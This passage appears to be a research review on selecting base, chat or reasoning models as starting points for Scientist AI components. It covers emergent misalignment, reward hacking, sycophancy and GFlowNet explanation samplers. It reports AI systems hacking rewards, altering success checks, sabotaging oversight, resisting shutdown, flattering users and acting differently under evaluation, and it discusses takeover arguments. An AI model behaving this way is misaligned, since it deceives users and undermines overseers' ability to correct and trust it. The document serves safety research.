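The persona account explains the misbehavior by what insecure code suggests about its writer. Someone who slips security holes into a program is more likely than average to be malicious, so training on such code makes malicious characters more likely in every context. Marks and colleagues point out that the effect largely disappears when the prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, although the code is the same, because writing it is then just following instructions. They also cite *Persona Features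 Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), which found a feature inside OpenAI's GPT-4o that strongly controlled the misbehavior and was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the effect depends on safety training, which the fine-tuning might simply reverse. They repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every request, without any refusal training. It became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. This makes pretraining a more likely source of the bad character. However, both versions had been through chat training, so the result does not show what the same fine-tuning would do to a base model.

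Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the persona account. They fine-tuned six chat models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in 12 combinations of model and dataset. Before fine-tuning, they recorded each model's internal activity on the training prompts and on 822 test prompts, and measured how far each test prompt lay from the center of the training set. The fine-tuned models behaved worse on test prompts closer to that center, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and bad behavior. The correlation was −0.07 before fine-tuning.

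They also compared fine-tuned models with models that had only been told to be evil, and found no consistent relation to distance in the second group. They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a switch to a general evil persona. Changing only the format of the data, from advice to code or from code to advice, cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average.

Their evidence counts against a character that takes over everywhere. It is weaker against the milder claim that fine-tuning makes a bad character more likely in contexts like the training data, which the weighted-average picture also predicts. The comparison with prompted models is also noisy, with an average correlation near zero but values of −0.66 for one model and +0.69 for another. The −0.73 figure comes from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts at the best-performing layer of each network, so the relation for a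 single prompt is probably weaker.

Either explanation is a problem for a fine-tuned Predictor. Its builder would train it on statements in factual syntax and then query it in the same syntax, so nearly every real query would lie close to the training data. A systematic fault in that data, such as labels that understate one kind of risk, would spread most easily to those queries.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open-source models. Larger models tended to be more severely misaligned (a correlation of 0.67). In most cases the models learned their task before they became misaligned, so stopping the training early avoided the misalignment. Li and colleagues found emergent misalignment in much smaller models, but they kept only test prompts that could plausibly receive an evil answer. On the eight general questions from the original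 study, one of their models gave coherent misaligned answers only 4.5% of the time.

Cleaner pretraining text does not seem to stop misbehavior on one task from spreading. Tice and colleagues report that their documents about well-behaved AIs failed as a defense. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the share of "bad" examples in the pretraining of small models on artificial tasks from 32.5% to 100%, and found little effect on how widely misbehavior on an easy task later spread. Because even the lowest share was large, the experiment does not show what would happen if a network had never seen such examples.

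### The argument that imitation is safe

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) make the strongest case for not worrying much about base models. They argue that an advanced system trained only to imitate people would very likely not take control of humanity and then cause or allow its extinction. No human has ever gained such control, and very few would accept extinction if they did. A system that did both would be a very poor imitation of a person, and training pushes it toward being indistinguishable from one. Cohen also co-authored the two Scientist AI papers from 2025 and 2026.

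Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments for the opposite conclusion, most of which involve a goal-seeking process, or subagent, inside the imitator. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that good prediction requires choosing what to attend to, that these choices must serve a goal, and that control over humanity would help with almost any goal. Cohen and Hutter reply that the subagent has only ever seen its choices affect the computation that produces the next prediction. A model of the world limited to that computation explains everything the subagent has experienced. It is also simpler than a model that includes effects through the hardware on the rest of the Earth, so the subagent has no reason to believe that it can affect anything outside the computation.

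In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues described a subagent that performs well in training so that it survives until deployment, when it can pursue its real goal. Cohen and Hutter apply this argument to imitators and give the same reply, along with a second one. The second is that during training, such a subagent only ever approves the output of the part of the network that does the imitating. A constant "yes" would work equally well, so training would gradually put the subagent's weights to better use. Cohen and Hutter trust this reply less because it depends on the network's architecture.

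Yudkowsky argued that a network able to simulate human planning must contain a planner, which will discover that power is useful. Cohen and Hutter answer that the simulated planner plans for the simulated person's situation, and nothing in the network carries the plan out. Gwern Branwen imagined a model that starts writing as a superintelligent AI in a story and continues the story to its end. Cohen and Hutter answer that human authors do not know how to take over the world, so an imitation of one would produce a story's plot rather than a working plan.

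The coin-flip result fits their view, as does *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), which Bengio co-authored. The paper describes the base policy of current language models as "purely predictive" and attributes the danger to the reinforcement learning that developers add.

A Guardrail can fail badly without any plan to take over the world. An ordinary manipulative person could easily make a lonely user more vulnerable over time, as in the mental-health example of Bengio and colleagues, and a faithful imitation of that person would do it too. Cohen and Hutter claim only that extinction is unlikely, so this does not refute them, but their argument does little to rule out the harms a Guardrail is supposed to catch.

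The premise that no demonstrator has ever taken over also depends on the demonstrators being human. Marks and colleagues note that text about earlier AI systems now enters the pretraining data of later ones. Logs of the agents that escaped containment in 2026 would also be demonstrations if they entered that data.

The reply about subagents is harder to test, but one result weakens it slightly. According to Marks and colleagues, Hua and colleagues trained the model Llama Nemotron on documents stating that it adds type hints to Python code only when it is being evaluated. The model then added type hints when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated. A network can therefore match its outputs to general statements about itself without being shown examples of doing so. This is far from a subagent that plans around its deployment.

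The argument also assumes that the imitation is good, which is least certain outside the range of the demonstrations. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen et al., 2022) proves that if an event is unlikely when the demonstrator acts, its probability is bounded when the imitator acts. However, the proof applies to an imitator that can ask the demonstrator what to do, which a Predictor fine-tuned on a fixed dataset cannot. Emergent misalignment shows how far behavior can shift in contexts that the fine-tuning data did not cover.

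The most important disagreement may be about ability. Cohen and Hutter rely on the idea that a network that imitates human drives should also imitate human limits. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues worry about human-like drives, including self-preservation, combined with superhuman capabilities. A pure base model is unlikely to combine them, but a Predictor is supposed to become more accurate than the people whose text it learned from. Cohen and Hutter's argument doesn't cover a base model fine-tuned to be more accurate than people.

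### What to assume about a base model

A builder should assume that a base model can write as nearly any kind of character common in its training text, including manipulators, flatterers and the hostile AIs of fiction. The evidence does not support assuming that the model pursues one goal in every context, although a few coin flips are too little evidence to rule this out.

The hypothetical calculation for the safety theorem assumed that one network in 1,000 had a dangerous disposition. If the simulator account is right, almost every network pretrained on ordinary text can play a manipulator, so the risk is low only if queries rarely bring out that character.

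Some queries would reliably lead a base model to write as a deceptive character. Suppose the Guardrail reads a conversation in which a chatbot is manipulating a user. In this invented example, the network starts with odds of 1:999 that the chatbot is a manipulator, and each reply is three times as likely from a manipulator as from an honest speaker. After seven replies, the odds are 3⁷:999, or a probability of about 69%, and after ten the probability is about 98%. An observer would correctly use this inference to raise the estimated risk of the next reply. But a base model asked to continue the conversation would use it to write more like the manipulator, who would say that the reply is harmless. Its errors would then fall on the harmful replies, and the Guardrail's subtraction would not cancel them.

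The wording of the query therefore strongly affects which character a base model takes on. Marks and colleagues describe how fourteen example conversations in the prompt are enough to make one act as a rudimentary assistant, and example forecasts could presumably make it act as a forecaster. Calling the model an AI assistant leads it to draw on whatever its training text says about AI assistants. Placing the query inside a transcript encourages the model to reply as one of the speakers, while a third-person record of who said what makes it more natural to answer as an observer, which is the aim of contextualization.

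Careful wording alone is probably not a reliable control. When Li and colleagues added a few random tokens to the end of a question, barely changing its meaning, their fine-tuned models' harmfulness scores varied by 50 to 75 points on a 100-point scale. Those models had been trained to misbehave, so the figure overstates the problem for an ordinary base model, but a slight change to a safe phrasing may still make it unsafe.

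## Dispositions added by chat training and reinforcement learning

Unlike pretraining, chat training and reinforcement learning reward a model for what its text accomplishes. They can therefore turn a tendency that a base model shows only when it writes as certain characters into default behavior. A builder choosing starting weights needs to know how much these stages add to what a base model already has, and whether any of the additions could matter in a component that only reports probabilities.

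### Reward for approval

Chat training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce good replies to example prompts. In preference training, which comes next, raters pick the better of two replies to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by scoring each reply. Reinforcement learning then trains the chat model to produce replies with high scores. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, because it could otherwise drift into strange text that happens to score well.

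If this training reached its optimum, the result would follow a simple formula, in which β sets the strength of the penalty:

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × exp(r / β)

Suppose a user asks whether her business plan will work, and the model answers "yes" 30% of the time before preference training. Raters prefer "yes", which scores 1 point more than "no", and β is 0.5. (All figures in this example and the next are invented.) Training multiplies the odds of "yes" by e², or about 7.4, which raises its probability to 76%. A forecaster would need fairly strong evidence about the plan to move that far. Here the change came from raters' preferences, the kind of training signal that consequence invariance forbids.

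Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chat model on a fixed set of rated pairs to make the preferred reply in each pair more likely relative to the other. DPO would probably fail the requirement too, even though training on fixed pairs looks more like pretraining, because the pairs record how replies affected raters and the optimum has the same form as the formula above.

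### Reward for task success

A reasoning model in training attempts each problem many times, and an automatic grader passes or fails each attempt. Each update makes the steps of successful attempts more likely and those of failed attempts less likely. Nobody specifies the steps, so training reinforces any method that leads to a pass.

Suppose that 2% of a model's programs solve a task, 1% print the outputs that the tests expect without solving it, and 97% fail. Training that raises the odds of passing by a factor of 1,000, without distinguishing real solutions from fakes, brings the pass rate to 97%. About a third of the passing programs are still fakes, so fakes rise from 1% of all attempts to 32%. On a harder task, where only 0.01% of attempts are real solutions and 1% are still fakes, 99% of the attempts that training strengthens are fakes. Researchers call this kind of faking reward hacking,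 and the example suggests why it is worst on tasks near the limit of a model's ability.

### Bengio's explanation of misbehaving agents

In his September 2026 post on misbehaving agents, Bengio attributes their behavior to training that has them imitate text written by people pursuing goals and rewards them for success and approval. He argues that after training, the system still behaves as if the rewards were coming, although developers used them only to adjust the weights. He suggests predicting what a more capable agent will do by asking what a rational goal-seeker would do. He describes the account as a set of hypotheses and says that words like "seek" are shorthand for observable behavior.

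Bengio applies this to several kinds of misbehavior. Models flatter because telling people what they want to hear often scores better than telling the truth. They may act to preserve themselves because staying in operation helps with almost any other goal and self-preservation is a pervasive theme in human writing. The Italian news site TuttoTech summarizes more of the argument in *Yoshua Bengio mette in guardia dagli agenti IA* (2026). Bengio links reward hacking to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop being reliable once people make it a target. He cites the incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which OpenAI's agents found how to alter the files or programs that determined whether they had succeeded. He also suggests that agents with overlapping goals have reason to coordinate, and that developers may already reward groups of agents for shared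 success, though the companies have not published the details.

According to the TuttoTech summary, Bengio concludes that correcting bad behaviors one at a time would be an endless task, because flattery and cheating may both come from optimizing imperfect goals. If he is right, a builder who trained flattery out of a chat model would still have to deal with its other dispositions.

The account is hard to test because imitation and reward would often produce the same behavior. A builder who sees a chat model flatter its users cannot tell from that alone whether the base model would have done so too. Finding out requires testing the model at successive stages of training, and such tests now exist for sycophancy.

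### Where sycophancy comes from

Sharma and colleagues showed in 2023 that sycophancy was common in AI assistants. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), they tested five assistants on open-ended writing tasks and looked for replies that matched the user's views, gave way on matters of fact or repeated the user's mistakes. They also found that people and reward models often preferred a well-written sycophantic reply, which suggested that training for approval was a likely cause.

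Sycophancy persisted in later models. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes 2025 tests in which a statement such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with a wrong belief 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1% across seven model families. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared the independent judgments of seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with their replies to users. On posts about moral conflicts, all seven shifted from blaming the poster to clearing them significantly more often than the reverse. This is mildly encouraging for a Predictor because it suggests that a model can hold a more candid estimate than the one it gives the user.

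*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) presents the strongest challenge to the approval explanation. The study tested three small models, whose developers had released checkpoints from each stage of training, on three existing benchmarks. The first measures how often a model gives up a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when faced with increasingly forceful objections. The second measures how often a model sides with a user who describes their background and beliefs and asks which of two positions it supports. A model that ignored the user's views would score about 50%. The third measures whether personal advice flatters the user, for example by validating their feelings or accepting a doubtful premise. The table gives the sycophancy scores in percent.

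| Test | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Agrees with user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
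| Flatters in personal advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Most of the agreement with opinions and most of the flattery was already present after supervised fine-tuning. On questions with a correct answer, the base models backed down more often than the fully trained ones. This may be imitation, since people often back down in written arguments when faced with a confident rebuttal that includes a citation.

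OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 also went through a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The score rose across that stage in five of the six comparisons, by 0.3 to 11.7 points. The largest rise, in OLMo 3's agreement with opinions, exceeded the combined effect of its supervised fine-tuning and preference training on that test. Rewarding checkable answers has no obvious connection with flattery, and Yang and colleagues do not explain the rise. Most of the other increases are small enough to be noise.

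Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activity separating answers that agreed with the user from answers that disagreed, then measured how strongly the training examples pointed toward agreement. Examples from supervised fine-tuning scored about as high as examples from preference training, and there were 7 to 43 times as many of them. The highest-scoring datasets were often ones that asked the model to adopt a persona, which fits the view that fine-tuning selects characters. However, in all three models, the replies that raters preferred scored higher on average than the rejected ones, so preference training also pushed toward agreement, even if supervised fine-tuning had already produced most of it.

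This result probably understates the role of approval in commercial chat models. In the preference stage, all three developers used DPO or a related method on fixed pairs instead of scoring fresh replies with a reward model, which gives a model less opportunity to discover new ways of pleasing raters. Yang and colleagues also point out that frontier models that had already been through preference training wrote much of the supervised fine-tuning data, so some of the sycophancy may have come indirectly from approval. The finding still matters to a builder, because a checkpoint from before preference training is not much less sycophantic than the finished chat model.

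### Reward hacking that spreads

An experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* bears on Bengio's idea that misbehaviors share a source. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train two versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, one of which learned to hack its reward on coding tasks. During training, that version also became more deceptive about tools and more likely to sabotage oversight, while both behaviors became less common in the other, baseline version.

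This suggests that a flawed grader can do damage well beyond the tasks it grades. The baseline improved, which suggests that reinforcement learning on task success does not always make a model worse. Only the developer knows how often the graders rewarded fakes, which is a problem for anyone else building on the model. The experiment tested behavior with tools and under oversight, so it does not show whether a reward-hacking model would also misstate probabilities.

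### Resistance to shutdown

Schlatter and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would let a shutdown interrupt their work. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the test in detail. Thirteen models worked through a list of mathematics problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, they learned that running the command again would start a script that shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

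Adding an instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate of shutdown resistance to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the prompt made clear that shutdown should happen even if it interfered with the task. It fell to 2% only when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

Thorstad, a philosopher, thinks this falls far short of showing that future systems would resist shutdown when the stakes are catastrophic. The test was a single task that involved no significant harm, and most of the lasting resistance came from one of the thirteen models. He also cites work by Rajamanoharan and Nanda at Google DeepMind, who eliminated the resistance in three leading models either by explaining how to carry out the shutdown or by telling the models that a more capable system would replace them.

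That last result is hard to reconcile with a drive for self-preservation, which news of a replacement should trigger. The resistance looks more like the result of unclear instructions and a strong habit of finishing the assigned task. Thorstad also objects on theoretical grounds that survival is useful for many goals taken one at a time, but an agent may have several, and respect for people's wishes could outweigh the benefit of continuing to operate. Bengio's argument about instrumental goals therefore needs an extra assumption about what else the system's training has rewarded.

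Schlatter and colleagues tested finished models, so their results cannot show which stage of training produced the habit. Reward for completing tasks is a plausible cause, but comparing the base and trained versions of one model would give better evidence.

### The trade-off between predicting and acting

Training with reward can also damage a language model's ability to predict text, which is what makes it attractive as a starting point. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared the base models Llama 2 and OLMo with chat models made from them. The study measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the words that actually come next. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

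The chat models did worse than their base models on every kind of text tested, including web pages, scientific papers and the assistant conversations they were supposed to be good at. They still lagged after both kinds of model were trained further on the test domains. They also did poorly on a separate test that used only the ranking of possible next words, so a distorted probability scale does not fully explain the gap.

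Li, Shi and colleagues propose that to plan a long, coherent reply, a model has to make its own later words predictable, so it concentrates probability on a narrower range of text. When the chat models continued their own writing, their most likely next token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. They also reused phrases across replies. For a typical prompt, the most common ten-token sequence appeared in about 60 of 100 separately generated replies. Predicting other people's text requires preserving the uncertainty that planning reduces, and the researchers argue that some trade-off between the two would remain under any training method if the network's capacity were fixed.

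The evidence comes from a few older models, with one training run each, so the size of the effect in current models is uncertain. It also concerns calibration on text rather than on truth. A forecaster is calibrated on truth if about 70% of the statements it rates at 70% are true. A chat model could become worse at guessing the next word of a news story and still be well calibrated on truth. The result does mean that a builder cannot assume a chat model's token probabilities carry the same information as its base model's.

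The narrowing may matter more for the Explainer than for the Predictor, because averaging over several sets of intermediate statements helps little if the sets are nearly identical.

### Which dispositions matter when the output is a probability

A Predictor cannot edit a shutdown script or tamper with a test file, but the tendencies behind such behavior could still bias its numbers.

Agreement with the user is the clearest case because it needs no tools or plan. As in the earlier bridge example, a Predictor should move somewhat toward the user's view, by the amount Bayes' rule gives. Suppose it gives a claim a probability of 0.6, and users like this one express confidence 1.2 times as often about true claims as about false ones. After the user expresses confidence, the probability should be about 0.64. If the Predictor gives 0.8, it has treated the remark as more than twice as strong as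 it is. According to Yang and colleagues, Atwell and colleagues used a Bayesian framework to argue that rational updating does not fully explain sycophancy in language models.

In a Guardrail, such a bias is dangerous when the agent under review vouches for its own action. In another invented example, the agent adds "I have checked that this is safe", and the true chance of harm is 12% with the action and 1% without it. The increase in log-odds is 2.6, which exceeds a threshold of 2, so the Guardrail blocks the action. If a habit of agreement lowers the first estimate by 1.5 in log-odds, to 3%, the increase is only 1.1 and the action goes through. The agent's assurance appears in only one of the two queries, so subtracting one estimate from the other does not remove its effect.

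Overconfidence is probably less dangerous for a Guardrail than it sounds. If a component multiplies every log-odds by 1.5, its forecasts become much less accurate, and a 2% risk becomes 0.3%. But the log-odds difference between a 10% risk and a 1% baseline grows from 2.4 to 3.6, so the Guardrail blocks more. A uniform distortion like this is also fairly easy to detect and correct. Overconfidence that appears only on some subjects, or only in familiar-sounding text, would not have these advantages.

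The hardest disposition to deal with may be tailoring answers to a grader. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that models can detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behavior. A component that kept this disposition could give careful probabilities on questions that look like a benchmark and careless or slanted ones in deployment. Even if it never developed a harmful aim, its test scores, including those for sycophancy and overconfidence, would be weaker evidence of how it performs in real use.

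Finally, a component built from an agent might retain the agent's tendency to finish tasks, and so underestimate the harm of a step that would complete the task at hand. This is speculative, but the Guardrail's subtraction would not remove such an error either.

### Ranking the starting points

A base model is the best starting point for a Predictor, followed by a chat model and then a reasoning model. The evidence is stronger for some parts of this order than for others.

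Avoiding sycophancy is a weaker reason to choose a base model over a chat model than one might expect. The base models that Yang and colleagues tested agreed with users' opinions about 72% of the time and gave up many correct answers, so a builder would have to train against sycophancy with either model. Better reasons are that a base model predicts text more accurately and that nobody has rewarded it for its effects on people. Its errors come from imitation, and careful wording and contextualization at least have a chance of controlling those.

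Ranking reasoning models below chat models is more of a judgment call. The baseline version of o3-mini improved during reinforcement learning, and a reasoning model trained only against reliable answer keys might be a better choice than a chat model that flatters heavily. But most reasoning models have also had chat training, so they usually carry the risks of both. Developers of the strongest ones have rewarded them for long tasks with tools, where graders are easiest to fool, and rarely publish enough for an outsider to judge how often graders were fooled.

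However, a builder who starts from a base model loses a great deal of ability. A base model does not reliably work through a hard problem before it answers, and reinforcement learning is the usual way to teach it to. This matters least in ordinary forecasting, where knowledge and calibration are more important than long chains of deduction, and most in a Guardrail that screens a highly capable agent. A weak Guardrail's mistakes may be unrelated to harm, but an agent that can submit many proposals will eventually submit one that exploits them. At that point the safer weights no longer make the system safer, so it becomes important to know whether a reasoning model can recover the candor of a base model.

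A builder could partly avoid this choice by having a reasoning model write proofs and programs, checking them mechanically, and training a Predictor that starts from a base model on the verified results. The Scientist AI design allows this because it accepts proofs and program outputs as facts. The Predictor would gain some of the reasoning model's ability without inheriting its weights. But the reasoning model would still influence which facts entered the dataset, and Bengio and colleagues require that nobody curate the data adversarially. The builder would therefore have to choose the problems independently of the model and keep the failures as well as the successes.

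## Fine-tuning a language model to sample explanations

Of the two trained components, the Explainer looks better suited to a pretrained language model, because its output is text. But a language model writes from left to right, so it can continue from a question toward an answer, whereas an explanation has to fit an outcome that comes after it. *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023), which Bengio co-authored, presents a way to fine-tune a language model to write explanations that fit a later outcome. Bengio and colleagues (2026) compare the Explainer's proposals to the chains of reasoning that such methods produce.

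### The hidden text and the target

The method treats an explanation as a hidden text Z between a starting text X and an outcome Y. In one of the paper's examples, X is "The cat was hungry", Y is "Now the cat is sleepy, not hungry", and Z is "She ate a mouse". A language model's probability for the outcome is a sum over every possible Z:

p(Y | X) = Σ p(Z | X) × p(Y | X, Z)

The first factor is the model's probability of writing Z after X, and the second is its probability of writing Y after both. The target distribution gives each Z its share of this sum:

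p(Z | X, Y) = p(XZY) / Σ p(XZ′Y), summed over all possible texts Z′

Here p(XZY) is the probability of the three texts in a row. Computing it for one candidate takes a single pass through the network, but the sum in the denominator would need a pass for every text that could fill the gap, so we can't sample from the target directly. Older methods repeatedly alter a starting text until the results settle into the right proportions, which can be very slow for each new question. Hu and colleagues instead train an amortized sampler, a network that learns to sample from the distribution and can then handle new questions by generating text from left to right.

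### The loss and the training samples

The sampler is a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which learns to produce objects with probability proportional to a score called the reward. Most reinforcement learning instead looks for the highest reward. In *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, Jain, Deleu and colleagues (2023) use drug design to show why this is useful. A chemist's estimate of how well a molecule binds to its target is only a rough guide to whether it will work in the body, so a varied set of good candidates is more useful than the single molecule with the best estimate.

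For explanations, the reward for Z is p(XZY). Hu and colleagues train the sampler q with this loss, where Z has n tokens and the sum covers every pair of positions with 0 ≤ i < j ≤ n:

L(Z) = Σ ( log [ R(i) × q(i→j) × q(stop | j) / ( R(j) × q(stop | i) ) ] )²

R(i) is the reward that the first i tokens of Z would earn as a complete explanation. The term q(i→j) is the probability that the sampler, having written the first i tokens of Z, then writes tokens i+1 through j exactly as in Z. The term q(stop | i) is the probability that it ends the text after token i.

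Each bracket compares the sampler's probability of producing the longer text, divided by its probability of producing the shorter one, with the longer text's reward divided by the shorter one's. The loss is zero when the two ratios are equal. If the longer text has twice the reward but the sampler produces both equally often, that pair adds (log ½)², or about 0.48. The formula uses only ratios of rewards, so the sum over all texts, which is impossible to compute, drops out.

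A flexible enough network could bring this loss to zero on every text at once, so the training texts can come from any source that gives every text some chance of appearing. Hu and colleagues train on a mix of the sampler's current output, its output with the randomness turned up or down, and a store of earlier samples. For some tasks, they put good explanations into the store before training.

The sampler begins as a copy of the language model that supplies the rewards. The researchers freeze the copied weights and train a much smaller set of added weights, a technique called LoRA. For GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, they trained about 80 million added weights.

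Hu and colleagues describe this as a kind of reinforcement learning, but the reward is a probability computed by a fixed model, so it doesn't depend on a rater's approval or any other effect on the world. This is inference-only fine-tuning, in which the only training signal is closeness to a target distribution. It appears to satisfy the plain-language form of consequence invariance.

### What the experiments found

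Hu and colleagues began with a toy problem, prompting an instruction-tuned version of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, for random integers between 0 and 100. Its answers were far from uniform. Training with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that maximizes reward, taught it to give valid numbers but didn't remove the skew, because every valid number earned the same reward. GFlowNet training toward a uniform target reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's answers and that target from 3.37 to about 0.0001.

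In another task, GPT-2 Large filled in the missing fourth sentence of five-sentence stories. The sampler trained on 900 stories, and GPT-4 then rated the coherence of 100 new ones on a scale of 1 to 5. Stories averaged 2.4 when completed by prompting, 2.7 with supervised fine-tuning and 3.4 with the GFlowNet. Stories with their original sentences scored 4.3.

The GPT-J sampler labeled movie reviews as objective or subjective by generating ten reasons for each review and taking a majority vote over the resulting answers. With 20 labeled examples, it reached 81.1% accuracy, compared with 69.1% for supervised fine-tuning. With 50 examples, supervised fine-tuning was slightly more accurate, at 89.7% compared with 87.7%.

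The largest gains were in addition and subtraction with a calculator that handled only two numbers at a time. The training data had 50 worked solutions and 1,000 problems with answers only, all with three or four numbers. The table gives percent accuracy on new problems.

| Method (GPT-J, 6 billion parameters) | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with 20 worked examples | 35.5 | 21.0 | 10.5 |
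| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.1 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| PPO | 30.6 | 13.7 | 5.6 |
| GFlowNet fine-tuning | 95.2 | 75.4 | 40.7 |

PPO's failure is relevant to building an Explainer. The language model gave high scores to some strings of symbols that were not valid calculations, and PPO learned to produce them. A sampler that matches the whole distribution produces such strings only in proportion to their probability.

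Hu and colleagues had to adjust the scorer in two of these tasks. In arithmetic, the pretrained model sometimes gave incorrect reasoning a very high probability, so they put three correct examples before each problem when scoring. In the story task, none of the pretrained models they tried could reliably recognize a plausible story, so they first fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on the whole story collection and used it as the scorer. They say their method "improves inference but not the knowledge in the LM", and that it does not address hallucination or poor calibration.

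### Later work

Researchers have since applied GFlowNet training to larger models and other tasks. *GFlowPO* (2026), which uses it to find better prompts, lists earlier applications to mathematics, puzzles and red-teaming (searching for inputs that make a model misbehave). *Latent Chain-of-Thought for Visual Reasoning* (2025) applies the same posterior and loss to questions about images, and claims that the approach inherently prevents reward hacking. That claim seems too strong, because if the scorer gives a wrong explanation a high probability, as GPT-J did in arithmetic, an exact sampler will keep producing it.

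*FlowRL* (2025) adapted the idea to long chains of reasoning, where reward maximization tends to narrow a model's output to a few kinds of solution. In *GFlowRL* (2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues simplified the algorithm by dropping an auxiliary network that estimated the total reward over all outputs. Their 14-billion-parameter model reached a rating of 2048 on the competitive programming site Codeforces, within 25 points of OpenAI's o3-mini. They also report stable training on a red-teaming task where FlowRL broke down.

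These results suggest that a large Explainer is feasible. They are weaker evidence about its safety, since the rewards in mathematics, programming and red-teaming presumably depend on whether an answer or an attack succeeds. Training a model to match a distribution defined by such rewards changes how varied its outputs are, but it still rewards success.

### Why a perfect sampler keeps the model's leanings

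The original method builds its target distribution from the pretrained model's own probabilities. Suppose X is the statement that a chemical plant opened beside a lake in March, Y is the statement that fish were dying there by June, and only three explanations are possible. The figures are all invented, and real texts would have far lower scores.

| Explanation Z | p(Z \| X) | p(Y \| X, Z) | Score | Exact sampler's share |
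|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plant leaked ammonia into the lake. | 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 60% |
| The plant's critics will never admit it, but an unusually hot spring is to blame. | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 30% |
| Infected fish entered the lake in April. | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 10% |

The second explanation is written the way an advocate for the plant would write it. Its first factor is 0.10 because people often write this way when a company is criticized, and that has little to do with what killed the fish.

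An exact sampler produces the advocate's text 30% of the time. Better training does not lower this figure, because the loss is zero only when the sampler matches the 60:30:10 split. If an undertrained sampler wrote the advocate's text only 20% of the time, further training would raise the figure to 30%.

Hu and colleagues sometimes sharpened the target by raising the scores to a power above 1. Squaring them in this example gives a ratio of 36:9:1 and cuts the advocate's share to about 20%, because a better explanation had the top score. If the advocate's text had scored highest, squaring would have raised its share.

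They also tried training the language model itself on the sampled explanations, which helped with movie reviews when there were very few examples. In the lake example, this would not change the proportions, because a model fitted exactly to the samples would write the advocate's text 30% of the time, and so would a sampler trained on the updated scores.

Fine-tuning can correct a pretrained model's biases when the target comes from a source other than that model. In the random-number experiment, GFlowNet training removed the starting model's skew by training it toward a uniform target that the researchers chose.

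### Scores from a separate Predictor

A builder could therefore score candidates with a separately trained Predictor, multiplying the probability that a candidate's claim is true by the probability of the outcome if it is. Contextualization would also change the candidates, reducing the advocate's sentence to the plain claim "The spring was unusually hot". The remark about critics would have to be added as a separate claim with its own probability, which could only lower the score.

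Suppose the Predictor gives the ammonia leak a probability of 0.10, and the deaths 0.6 if it happened. For the hot spring the two figures are 0.10 and 0.1, and for the infected fish 0.02 and 0.5. The scores are then 0.06, 0.01 and 0.01, and an exact sampler proposes the hot spring 12.5% of the time instead of 30%, without the advocacy. (More than one of these claims could be true, so the shares are how often the Explainer raises each claim, not the probability that it is the cause.)

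The hot spring's share fell because the Predictor rated it a poor explanation of the deaths. A Predictor that rated it a good one would rightly have raised the share. The share now depends on the Predictor's accuracy rather than on how often people write such sentences, so an error in the Predictor also becomes an error in the Explainer's target.

The starting weights could still matter if training is incomplete. Much of the training data comes from the sampler itself, so training barely corrects the probability of an explanation that the starting model almost never writes. Hu and colleagues' model performed quite poorly on an arithmetic task when they did not seed the store of training examples with worked solutions. A builder could reduce this problem by seeding the store with explanations from several sources, including some to which the starting model assigns low probability.

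### LawZero's reply

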